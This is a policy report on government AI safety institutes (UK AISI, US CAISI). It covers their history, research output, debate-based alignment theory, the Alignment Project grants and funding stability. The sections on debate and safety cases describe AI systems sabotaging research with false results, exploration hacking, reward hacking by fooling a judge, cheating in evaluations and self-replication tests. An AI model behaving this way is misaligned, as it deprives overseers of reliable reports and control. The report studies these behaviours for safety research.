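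Sandia was still bound by secrecy under the contract, and the Commission owned its records and decided whether to patent its inventions. The core of the contract still fitted on two or three pages in 1988, but its appendices had grown considerably as the government added requirements on accounting standards, small businesses and equal employment. Above all, the laboratory still depended on one customer. A contractor can hire physicists more easily than a ministry can, but it cannot continue a programme that the government no longer wants.

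Sandia's managers deliberately modelled it on Bell Labs, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor*. Martin Marietta, later part of Lockheed Martin, took over the contract from AT&T in October 1993, and a Honeywell subsidiary took over in 2017. By 2019 the laboratory had 12,920 staff, according to Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab* (2019). Its best-known invention is the clean room, the dust-free workspace that chip factories depend on. The clean room is very useful engineering, but it is not a discovery on the scale of laser cooling or public-key cryptography. Sandia's record for most of its AT&T years is therefore better evidence that a government can copy Bell Labs' organisation than that doing so produces fundamental science.

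Basic science became more important at Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. The laboratories still had to judge whether ageing warheads would work, so the Energy Department set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which replaced test explosions with supercomputer simulations and laboratory experiments on materials and fusion. The programme paid for the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which in December 2022 became the first laboratory to produce a fusion reaction that released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target.

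Stockpile stewardship is the closest of these cases to alignment, because both require confidence in a system that nobody can safely test under the conditions that matter most. Alignment may be much harder, though, because weapons scientists could check their simulations against records of about a thousand earlier explosions, and the physics of a warhead stays the same while AI systems change with each release.

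### What the Energy Department's laboratories do on AI

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It began at the Energy Department, and by July 2026 more than 15 federal agencies had joined, with over $5 billion in commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The first round of awards went to 278 projects. National laboratories led 87 and universities 168, Skinner reports for SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy. Further awards in October brought the first year's total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

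The Genesis Mission aims to use AI for science, and little of it appears to concern AI safety. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). The consortium that brings in companies and universities has four working groups, on model development and validation, data, computing, and robotics. Validation is the closest of these to safety, but checking that a model correctly predicts the behaviour of a plasma would not reveal whether a general-purpose AI system behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored. Some of the national security projects may include safety work, but the published totals do not list it separately.

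Genesis shows that public laboratories can attract resources from AI companies. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners have promised more than $800 million in support, including computing and access to AI models. But companies have more reason to help a laboratory that uses their models to design better materials than one that looks for faults in those models.

There is also a dispute over where the government's share of the money comes from. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of Congress, supports Genesis but has said that the administration's cuts will damage it. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), she cited a proposed 7% cut to the department's Office of Science for 2026, billions of dollars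 in cancelled grants, and the dismissal of "world-class scientists".

### The charge of bureaucracy

The Institute for Progress dismisses the national laboratories as "bureaucratically encumbered and limited in topical scope". Its plan for new laboratories gives no evidence for this, but Sandia's growing appendices and the content of Genesis do. An alignment researcher at Los Alamos would have to fit into a programme that the Energy Department built around energy, science and weapons.

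A related criticism is that much of the knowledge needed to make AI reliable and secure lies in universities, start-ups and AI companies, as Kraprayoon (2025) points out in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*. He includes the national laboratories but proposes running the wider effort through a consortium. Companies would contribute models and computing, and in return government-funded researchers would work on the companies' problems.

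Defenders can reply that the government chooses a laboratory's scope and has changed its mind before. Sandia worked only on weapons until 1973, when it became a laboratory with several programmes, and it later took on energy and the environment. Phillips's career suggests that even a narrow mission can leave plenty of room for fundamental research if managers interpret it generously. He also told Congress that one of the great strengths of American research was its spread across universities, companies, military laboratories and civilian agencies, and that centralising it would be a mistake. That is a good argument for making a public AI safety laboratory one of several homes for the work rather than the only one.

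The reply answers the charge of narrowness better than that of bureaucracy. A minister can widen a mission with one decision, but the rules on purchasing, security and hiring come from many decisions made over decades, most of them sensible on their own.

### Which conditions the successes shared

The table sets the four cases against the checklist of conditions from Bell Labs.

| Condition | NIST | GCHQ | Laboratory of Molecular Biology | Sandia |
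|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and predictable funding | Secure jobs, with project money from several agencies | Unclear | Five-year core grant | Government paid all costs |
| Mixed teams | Physicists working on practical clocks | Ellis had the idea and mathematicians made it work | Small groups sharing equipment | Research and engineering under managers from the Bell System |
| Insulation from competitors | Yes | Yes, and from outside colleagues too | Yes | Yes |
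| Access to the system | Built its own clocks and lasers | Protected the government's own communications | Studied proteins and cells directly | Designed the weapon parts itself |
| A user who adopts the results | Official timekeepers and the military | None for about a decade | Medicine and biotechnology companies | Weapons factories |

All four laboratories could work directly on what they were trying to understand, and they did not have to worry about losing customers to a rival. GCHQ had no early user, and its discovery had the least effect on the world, which is consistent with the checklist. Long-term funding looks helpful but less necessary than the Bell Labs story implies, since Phillips began laser cooling with almost none. Civil-service status did not decide the outcome either way.

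An AI safety institute has the first of the shared conditions from the start but lacks much of the second. AISI cannot build a frontier model the way NIST could build a clock, so it has to ask a company for one.

These cases show that government can host fundamental research. But all four, like Bell Labs, were chosen because they did something remarkable, so they can't show how often government succeeds. Governments have also privatised other public laboratories. At the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, British government scientists developed high-strength carbon fibre in the 1960s. The government merged the laboratory into a larger defence agency in 1991, and in 2001 turned most of that agency's successor into a company, QinetiQ.

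Even a strong record gives a laboratory limited protection. The MRC, which funds the Cambridge laboratory, plans to phase out long-term funding for its established research units, according to Times Higher Education's *MRC unit closures a ‘disaster’ for curiosity-led research* (2025). It is instead funding centres that each take on a defined challenge, with the potential to transform a field within 14 years, according to UKRI's *MRC Centres of Research Excellence*. Fourteen years is long for a grant, and the new centres may do well. But John Walker, who won a Nobel Prize in 1997, objects that officials will now plan what scientists used to choose for themselves, and he expects a disaster for curiosity-led research.

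## How much fundamental research the institutes do, in-house and by grant

Government laboratories have done first-rate fundamental science, but the AI safety institutes may not be doing any. Their publications fall into five kinds: tests of particular models, methods for testing, standards and guidelines, empirical science (experiments that look for causes or general patterns) and theory. Only empirical science and theory could count as mission-directed fundamental research.

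### What the institutes publish

The research agenda that the AI Security Institute published in May 2025 covers eleven areas. Six are risks: cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, crime, AI systems acting without human oversight, disruption to society, and influence over people. Two are about measurement. The other three are alignment, safeguards against misuse, and control, which means containing an AI system that might be misaligned.

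Much of the work on risks is testing. By the time of the agenda, the cyber team had more than 80 automated evaluations, and its experts also probed models by hand to find the limits of what the models could do. Another team had written 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The measurement teams develop statistical methods for drawing conclusions from a few test results. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes use it, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

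Alignment is the only one of the eleven areas built around mathematical proof. AISI says its research has an effect mainly by keeping governments informed, shaping international protocols, and helping companies fix their models. All three favour results that people can use soon. AISI leaves some sensitive work out of the published agenda, including the details of its research on dangerous science. The omitted work is more likely to be testing than theory, so the agenda may overstate how much of AISI's research is fundamental.

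CAISI does less fundamental research. Of the six official tasks NIST lists for it, four are mainly about evaluations and two are mainly about standards. A post on its research blog about AI agents that cheat in evaluations raises the good scientific question of why models cheat, but none of the six tasks commits CAISI to answering it.

### Five outputs as examples

| Output | Institute | Kind |
|---|---|---|
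| Assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Testing |
| AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents | AISI | Measurement method |
| Experiments on how chatbots persuade people | AISI | Empirical science |
| Sketch of a safety case based on debate | AISI | Theory |
| Prover-estimator debate | AISI, Google DeepMind and two universities | Theory |

The first and last rows are easy, but the other three need some defence.

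AgentHarm reported a scientific finding, that leading models were surprisingly willing to carry out malicious requests even when nobody had tried to trick them. But the finding was about the models of the time, and AISI has continued to use the tasks to test new models before release. AgentHarm belongs with the methods because people mostly use it as a testing tool.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) presents the persuasion experiments, published in *Science*, as a study of the "levers" of persuasion, meaning what makes a chatbot persuasive. The findings could apply to models that don't exist yet, which makes the study empirical science rather than just an unusually large evaluation. It is also mission-directed, since AISI studies influence over people as a risk. A related AISI study uses a guessing game in which a detective chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender,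 while the other player has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. People and a chatbot take both roles, so the researchers can measure how well the chatbot lies and detects lies. Neither study is about how to align a model, but the results matter for any alignment method that relies on human judges.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Engineers write them for regulators. AISI's sketch of one belongs with theory, even though it looks like a draft standard, because no company could use it yet. Its purpose is to work out what someone would have to prove before a company could use it.

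Five examples can't show what share of the institutes' work is fundamental research, and a list of research areas is a poor guide to how many people work in each. The experience of Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind and became AISI's chief scientist, gives a better idea of the pressures on researchers' time. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* reports that he began with about 80% of his technical advising on one narrow subject, safety cases, and ended with 80% spread across most of AISI's research teams and only 20% on alignment, though he enjoyed the variety.

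### How debate is supposed to work

AISI's most developed theoretical programme was Irving's work on debate. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, but this stops working when the answers are too complicated for people to judge. In debate, a second AI system helps the judge, either a person or a weaker model, find flaws in the answers.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One AI system makes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a certain function now returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program runs a different version of the library. The judge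 then only has to check which version the program runs.

Debate can greatly reduce the number of claims a judge has to check. Suppose every claim breaks down into ten smaller ones, and it takes six rounds of this to reach claims simple enough for a person to check. That produces a million simple claims, but a debate follows only one path down, so the judge checks one. If both debaters are skilful, the result is evidence of who would have won if the judge had checked everything, just as one game of Go is evidence of who is the better player.

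*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in the complexity class NEXP if the debaters play perfectly and the rules allow cross-examination. NEXP contains questions whose proofs may be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read. But perfect play assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

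Real debaters don't have that, so they run into the obfuscated arguments problem. In the example above, both sides might know that one of the ten parts is wrong but not which one. If the honest debater has to guess, they have a one in ten chance of picking the flawed part in each round, and a one in a million chance of guessing right in all six rounds. This problem had appeared in experiments by 2020. An earlier remedy made the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, but that gave up the saving that made debate attractive.

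### Prover-estimator debate

The new protocol changes which side has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

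Bob lost under the old rules if he couldn't find Alice's mistake, but the new rules require Alice to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities. If she has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities and she can't show that he is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. They also proved that an honest Alice wins if her argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion.

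Requiring arguments to be stable rules out some good ones. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent subclaims all to be true. If each has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion has about a 90% chance, but if each has a 99% chance, it drops to about 37%. Bob could defeat a good argument by lowering each estimate by less than a percentage point. The protocol rejects such arguments, so instability leads to missing answers rather than false ones. That is sensible, but debate would be much less useful if most hard questions in, say, AI research depended on long chains of exact steps.

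Irving was the only one of the paper's six authors who worked at AISI. Two were at Google DeepMind, and the other three were at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Texas at Austin. The university authors also found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability wrongly.

### A safety case with blanks in it

The safety case sketch was more of an in-house product, since all four authors had posts at AISI. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It works in a data centre with no outside connection. The company sends in a question, lets the system work for perhaps 12 hours, receives something like a research paper, and then resets the data centre. Debate is both how the company trains the system and how it keeps checking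 and retraining it in use. The case that this is safe has four steps:

1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game gives mostly correct answers.
3. It goes on doing so after the company puts it to work.
4. In this setting, a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster.

The sketch says that nobody can yet make a strong argument this way. The largest gap is in the first step, which needs a guarantee against exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Nobody knows how to give that guarantee. The second step needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and for this the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished at the time. The second step also needs stable arguments, but the sketch leaves the space for evidence of stability blank.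 Finally, it needs human judges who don't make systematic mistakes, which the sketch says will probably be among the hardest parts. For instance, a debater might use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the trick.

Safety engineers have criticised this line of work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI researchers write safety cases to justify a finished system, whereas in established industries a safety case guides the design and follows the system throughout its life. This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most, because the sketch starts with how to train the system and continues with retraining in use. But it is a plan for one hypothetical system, and no developer has yet had to maintain such a case over several years of changes.

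The sketch was good mission-directed research. It turned the goal of making AI honest into questions for complexity theorists, machine learning researchers and psychologists, and it made clear which of those questions had no answer.

### Tests of debate since 2025

The theory has improved quickly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to dispute. Suppose Alice argues that most published papers support some assumption by citing two thirds of them. If she is wrong about the majority, at most half support it, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching an error by checking one cited paper at random. If she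 had cited a bare majority of 50 papers out of 99, Bob would have had to check all 50 to be sure of finding an error, but under these rules he wins by pointing out that one error would overturn her claim.

Bob has a one in four chance in each round, so he catches Alice in about one of every 4,000 six-round debates. Some 20,000 debates would catch her with about 99% probability, while inspecting everything would take a million checks. Honesty is also the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. The earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average, and only for a Bob who adapts to Alice's strategy.

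Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers. Further progress therefore depends on assumptions about how people judge, and experiments are needed to find out which assumptions are true. This is good evidence for the Bell Labs practice of putting theorists next to experimenters.

The practical results are mixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model, the judge, accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against the model's answers, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the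 researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because nobody can tell when to stop training on questions without known answers. But the critic had to be limited to 150 words, because in early trials without a limit it won almost every debate by writing at great length.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with one-sided advocacy in five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a standard score, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument added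 almost nothing to the improvement from a single critique.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test with human judges. It reports five experiments with 507 participants in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, did not help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Pooling several judges' votes, with unequal weights, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

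These results are encouraging for debate, but the human judges did rather poorly. They chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time. The safety case needs people to be right about nearly everything they are asked, and these judges would not be reliable enough for that. Debate helped weaker AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could have been chance. Another hopeful sign is that AI debaters are most persuasive when they defend what they believe, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), although they sometimes write better arguments for the other side.

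All these experiments used short exchanges, not the many rounds of splitting and disputing that the theorems describe. They show that a critic often helps a judge, but not that debate can handle arguments that nobody could check in full.

AISI had asked for much of this work in its 2025 agenda, including research on whether, in practice, debate improves performance, training reaches the outcome that theory predicts, and obfuscated arguments appear. But the answers so far have come largely from Google DeepMind, universities and small independent groups. The clearest link between the theory and the large-scale training is Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, an author of both debate protocols and of the Kenton experiments, so in this case a company connected the theorists with the engineers.

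Other governments also contribute to fundamental research. Australia's AI Safety Institute collaborated on the theoretical paper *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), and the Australian industry department helped fund it.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) always planned to have outside researchers help solve these problems. In 2025, its alignment team argued that most of the open problems were modular, so a specialist could work on one without understanding the whole safety case. The team thought the existing list had enough useful work for ten times as many theorists. It planned to find people with the right expertise who weren't working on alignment and pay them to start.

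The Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, put that plan into practice. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). Staff shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets before outside experts reviewed the proposals. In February 2026 AISI announced 60 winners, about one applicant in 13. The winners were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

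By then the fund had grown to £27 million. Its partners include British research agencies, charities and investors, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, whose money creates a conflict of interest. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Researchers could also get computing power and regular advice from a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

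Much of this is fundamental research. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) lists its priority research areas roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and says it deliberately chose subjects that it thought other safety researchers underrated. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible models an ordinary optimiser will produce, but theirs follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned results. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems, including what happens when a designer can make a system forget. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the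 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

The government said in February 2026 that a second round was due, and AISI expected to open it that summer. By August, AISI had said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Whether grants can replace a shared building

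Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving AISI to move back to California for family reasons. He and other members of the alignment team then helped found Resolution, a Berkeley nonprofit that hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch with Irving, went too. The second round of grants disappeared around the same time, but it is unclear whether the departures caused this.

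Resolution's founding statement makes the best argument against relying on grants, and some of the people who wrote it had run a large grant programme. They write that science moves fastest when very talented people are "in the same building, talking regularly". If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have time for only a handful of exchanges. Resolution also gives examples of what a scattered field could miss. For instance, debate is no use if its safe outcome exists in theory but ordinary training never reaches it, so people who study debate need people who study how training works.

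This is hard to reconcile with the same team's view in 2025 that most problems were modular, though the two views are more compatible if they are about different stages of research. Once somebody has stated a conjecture precisely, a mathematician in another country can prove it. Working out which conjecture is worth proving takes much more conversation, and Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. The mistaken definition of stability in the first version of the prover-estimator theorem is a small example of that difficulty.

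AI progress makes the choice of problems even more important. Resolution points out that AI models have begun to settle well-known open questions in mathematics, such as Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which turned out to be false. When a model can prove a clearly stated theorem, it is less valuable than it was in 2025 to find a specialist to prove it, and more valuable to find people who can decide what to prove and notice when a proof has missed the point.

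AISI's grants offered some contact through the researcher assigned to advise each project. That is closer to having a good supervisor than to working at Bell Labs, where someone could walk down the corridor and watch a device fail. Some of AISI's other grants suit open-ended work even less. Its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Such milestones would be hard to write for an unexpected discovery like Phillips's finding that his atoms were colder than theory allowed.

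Even so, the case for grants is strong. Professors at Yale and Stanford are unlikely to leave for jobs in the British government, but a grant gets some of their time. Sixty projects can cover many more ideas than one team can. They are also spread across dozens of employers, so they don't all stop when a few people leave AISI. Written results can also reach other researchers quickly. Bergemann and Morris wrote a paper on incentives for AI with Andrew Koh in 2026, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* cited it the same year.

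Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November 2026 that AISI should not become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and it should not overstretch them. They are right about the strain on staff, since the features that made the Alignment Project better than an ordinary grant scheme, such as help with proposals and an expert to talk to, all took up researchers' time. But AISI was already a funder, and the best reason for it to be one is that its researchers knew which problems mattered. A general research council would have struggled to derive a question in complexity theory from a safety case.

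They propose that AISI instead work with ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, by helping it choose priorities and lending it technical staff. They have in mind subjects such as verifying what AI developers are doing, but the same division of labour could work for alignment. ARIA already contributes to the Alignment Project and runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI, which pays outside teams to work towards AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. Another possible home for alignment research is Britain's Fundamental AI Research Lab, though its name refers to AI in general, not alignment. Its £40 million is about one and a half times the Alignment Project's first round.

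Moving the grants to another agency would free AISI's staff from paperwork, but the government would still need its own people who can tell which theoretical questions matter for safety, and AISI lost several of them in 2026.

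## How stable the funding is

AISI shelved the second round of its basic research grants in the same year that the government promised it another £120 million. An institute's total budget is therefore a poor guide to whether its long-term research is secure. That depends more on how long the government has committed the money for, how likely it is to cut it within that time, and whether researchers may spend it on work that produces no early results.

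### How the two countries commit money

Britain sets most departmental budgets several years at a time, in a spending review. The Treasury decides the total, departments bid for shares of it, and the Treasury publishes a limit for each department in each year. Ministers then divide their department's money among the bodies it funds. Parliament must still approve the spending each year, but a government with a majority can expect that approval. The June 2025 review covered day-to-day spending until March 2029 and investment until March 2030. The government planned another review for 2027, and it can add money in a Budget before then.

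A department's spending limit does not guarantee funding for a laboratory inside it. Ministers can move money between bodies, and the department that AISI belonged to in 2025 no longer exists.

In the United States, Congress votes NIST's money one year at a time, in the act that also funds the Justice Department and several science agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). CAISI's share depends on a long process, which Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, set out for the agency:

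1. NIST sends the Commerce Department a request more than a year before the money would arrive.
2. The department and the White House budget office adjust the request to fit the administration's priorities.
3. The president sends a budget to Congress.
4. House and Senate committees write separate bills, and the two chambers agree on a single text.
5. The president signs it, and the executive branch reviews NIST's plan for spending the money.

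Congress rarely passes the annual funding act before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. The act for fiscal 2026 became law in January 2026, after a 43-day government shutdown. When an act is late, Congress usually passes a stopgap law, which keeps agencies running at about the previous year's rate and normally bars them from starting new programmes. Fiscal 2027 began on a stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

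Funding stability affects what a laboratory director can promise a new researcher. In early December 2026, AISI's director could reasonably say that the institute should have money until March 2029, a little over two years away. CAISI had about a week of enacted funding left. In practice Congress nearly always extends a stopgap, and NIST keeps its permanent staff from year to year, so a job at CAISI is much safer than that suggests. Congress has also usually let NIST carry unspent research money into later years. But CAISI's director could not promise a bigger team next year, or that a project begun now would still have a budget in its third year.

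Neither promise matches the five-year blocks of funding that the Laboratory of Molecular Biology received, or the telephone income that Bell Labs' managers could forecast. Work in alignment theory can easily take five years. Researchers had run into the obfuscated arguments problem by 2020, and the prover-estimator protocol, which addresses it, appeared in 2025. A team that worked on the problem throughout would have needed Congress to renew its funding about five times.

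### AISI's money since 2023

AISI began with £100 million, according to FAS, and now reports funding of £66 million a year. The New York Times puts total government backing at £360 million. The newspaper may have added the initial £100 million to four years of funding at the current rate, which comes to £364 million.

AISI's share of the 2025 Spending Review is harder to trace because ministers announced larger totals. One was £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also had to pay for a twentyfold increase in computing capacity and for training in technology skills, according to Mind the Product's *UK Government earmarks £2 billion for AI Action Plan*. The Prime Minister's Office has since cited £200 million from the same review for purposes that include testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Neither total shows how much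 AISI received or how much of that was for research.

The next addition had a clearer amount but unclear timing. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI "an additional £120 million" without giving a period, although it described a smaller item, £10 million for studying the effect of AI on jobs, as "per year". If AISI spent the £120 million in one year, its budget would rise from £66 million to £186 million for that year only. Spreading the money over three years would raise the budget to £106 million a year, which is enough to plan a larger permanent staff.

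HM Treasury said AISI should use the money to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks "through its testing and research", to build a shared scientific understanding by testing new systems, and to develop technical standards. Because these purposes include research, AISI's managers could spend some of the money on alignment theory without breaking any stated condition. But the Treasury mentions testing twice, and ministers will find it much easier to see whether AISI has tested the latest model than whether it has made progress on a theorem.

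Britain's record of funding AISI is short but encouraging. Governments under both main parties have put money into it, and the October package shows that ministers see it as part of national security, which is usually better protected from cuts than general science. But the same package that gave AISI £120 million also gave £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The field is growing fast, and future ministers who want to spend money on AI risks will have several other bodies to choose from.

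### CAISI's money and Congress

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. After inflation, that is a small cut. The statement that accompanied the act also set no minimum for CAISI. In it, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, as Federal Budget IQ reported.

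The administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, Gates and Szakal reported in June 2026. The stated aims were to speed up American innovation, spread American AI abroad and keep the country ahead of its competitors. CAISI would test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, do related research with industry, analyse leading Chinese models and track the state of AI. Much of this work is research in some sense, but almost all of it would have to produce results within the year.

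CAISI's increase would also come out of a shrinking budget. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so everything except CAISI would lose about $132 million. That includes the physics in which Phillips and Hall worked. The administration probably doesn't want NIST to do fundamental research on AI safety, since it proposes to cut the part of the agency that knows how to do fundamental research.

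Congress had not settled NIST's or CAISI's funding by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in May by 32 votes to 28, and most of the cuts fell on science, research and economic programmes, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had its bill in draft on 12 November. Until an act passes, CAISI has stopgap funding based on the old level, and the $28 million sought for it remains a request.

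Recent history suggests that Congress protects NIST from the largest proposed cuts. For fiscal 2026, the White House proposed cutting NIST's research budget by 17.5%, to $707.2 million, but Congress cut it by only 1.5%, according to a March 2026 budget update by Gates and Szakal. Still, for most of a year NIST's managers had to plan for a possible loss of $150 million. Such uncertainty gives managers good reason to put off hiring for long projects, even if the money eventually arrives.

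In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to make CAISI permanent by writing it into law, and to authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate bipartisan draft from the same month would authorise $100 million a year, but only for three years, Tech Jack Solutions reported. Neither was law by early December. Even if one passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money every year, and it could appropriate less than the authorised amount. The committee's bill would therefore make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not guarantee its director six years of funding.

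### Why the published figures differ

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $55 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most that Congress allowed for CAISI in fiscal 2026 |
| $11 million | The starting point in NIST's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan |
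| $20 million | The yearly sum in the House science committee's bill, which is not law |
| $27 million or $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $55 million | The minimum for all of NIST's AI research, including CAISI |

The $15 million figure is from the Institute for Progress (IFP) and includes a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. CAISI's predecessor got the loan to develop AI tests and advice for federal agencies, and the money was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. IFP also puts the 2027 request at $27 million, including an increase of $16 million, but NIST's budget office lists the increase as $17 million.

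Only $10 million of the $55 million is for CAISI, as a letter to Congress from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than 20 other organisations shows. Some sources wrongly attribute the full amount to CAISI, including *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), which calls it the centre's largest allocation in history.

The loan also matters for stability because it ran out in September 2026, just as the stopgap froze the ordinary appropriation. By IFP's figures, CAISI would have started fiscal 2027 with about a third less money than the year before, unless NIST moved funds to it from elsewhere. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible, so NIST could do this, but a director less friendly to CAISI could also move money away from it.

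### What a larger CAISI would cost

Advocates agree that CAISI needs several times its present budget, but they want it for different things.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored the bill to make CAISI permanent, told a hearing in July 2026 that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". He had proposed that sum as an amendment at the committee vote in June, then withdrawn it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right amount. He argued that the centre's duties, which are mainly to test and evaluate, had outgrown $20 million. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the July hearing that CAISI could use more money and said it should attract talented people for "tours of duty". That may be a sensible way to staff a testing centre, but people on tours of duty are unlikely to begin work that takes ten years.

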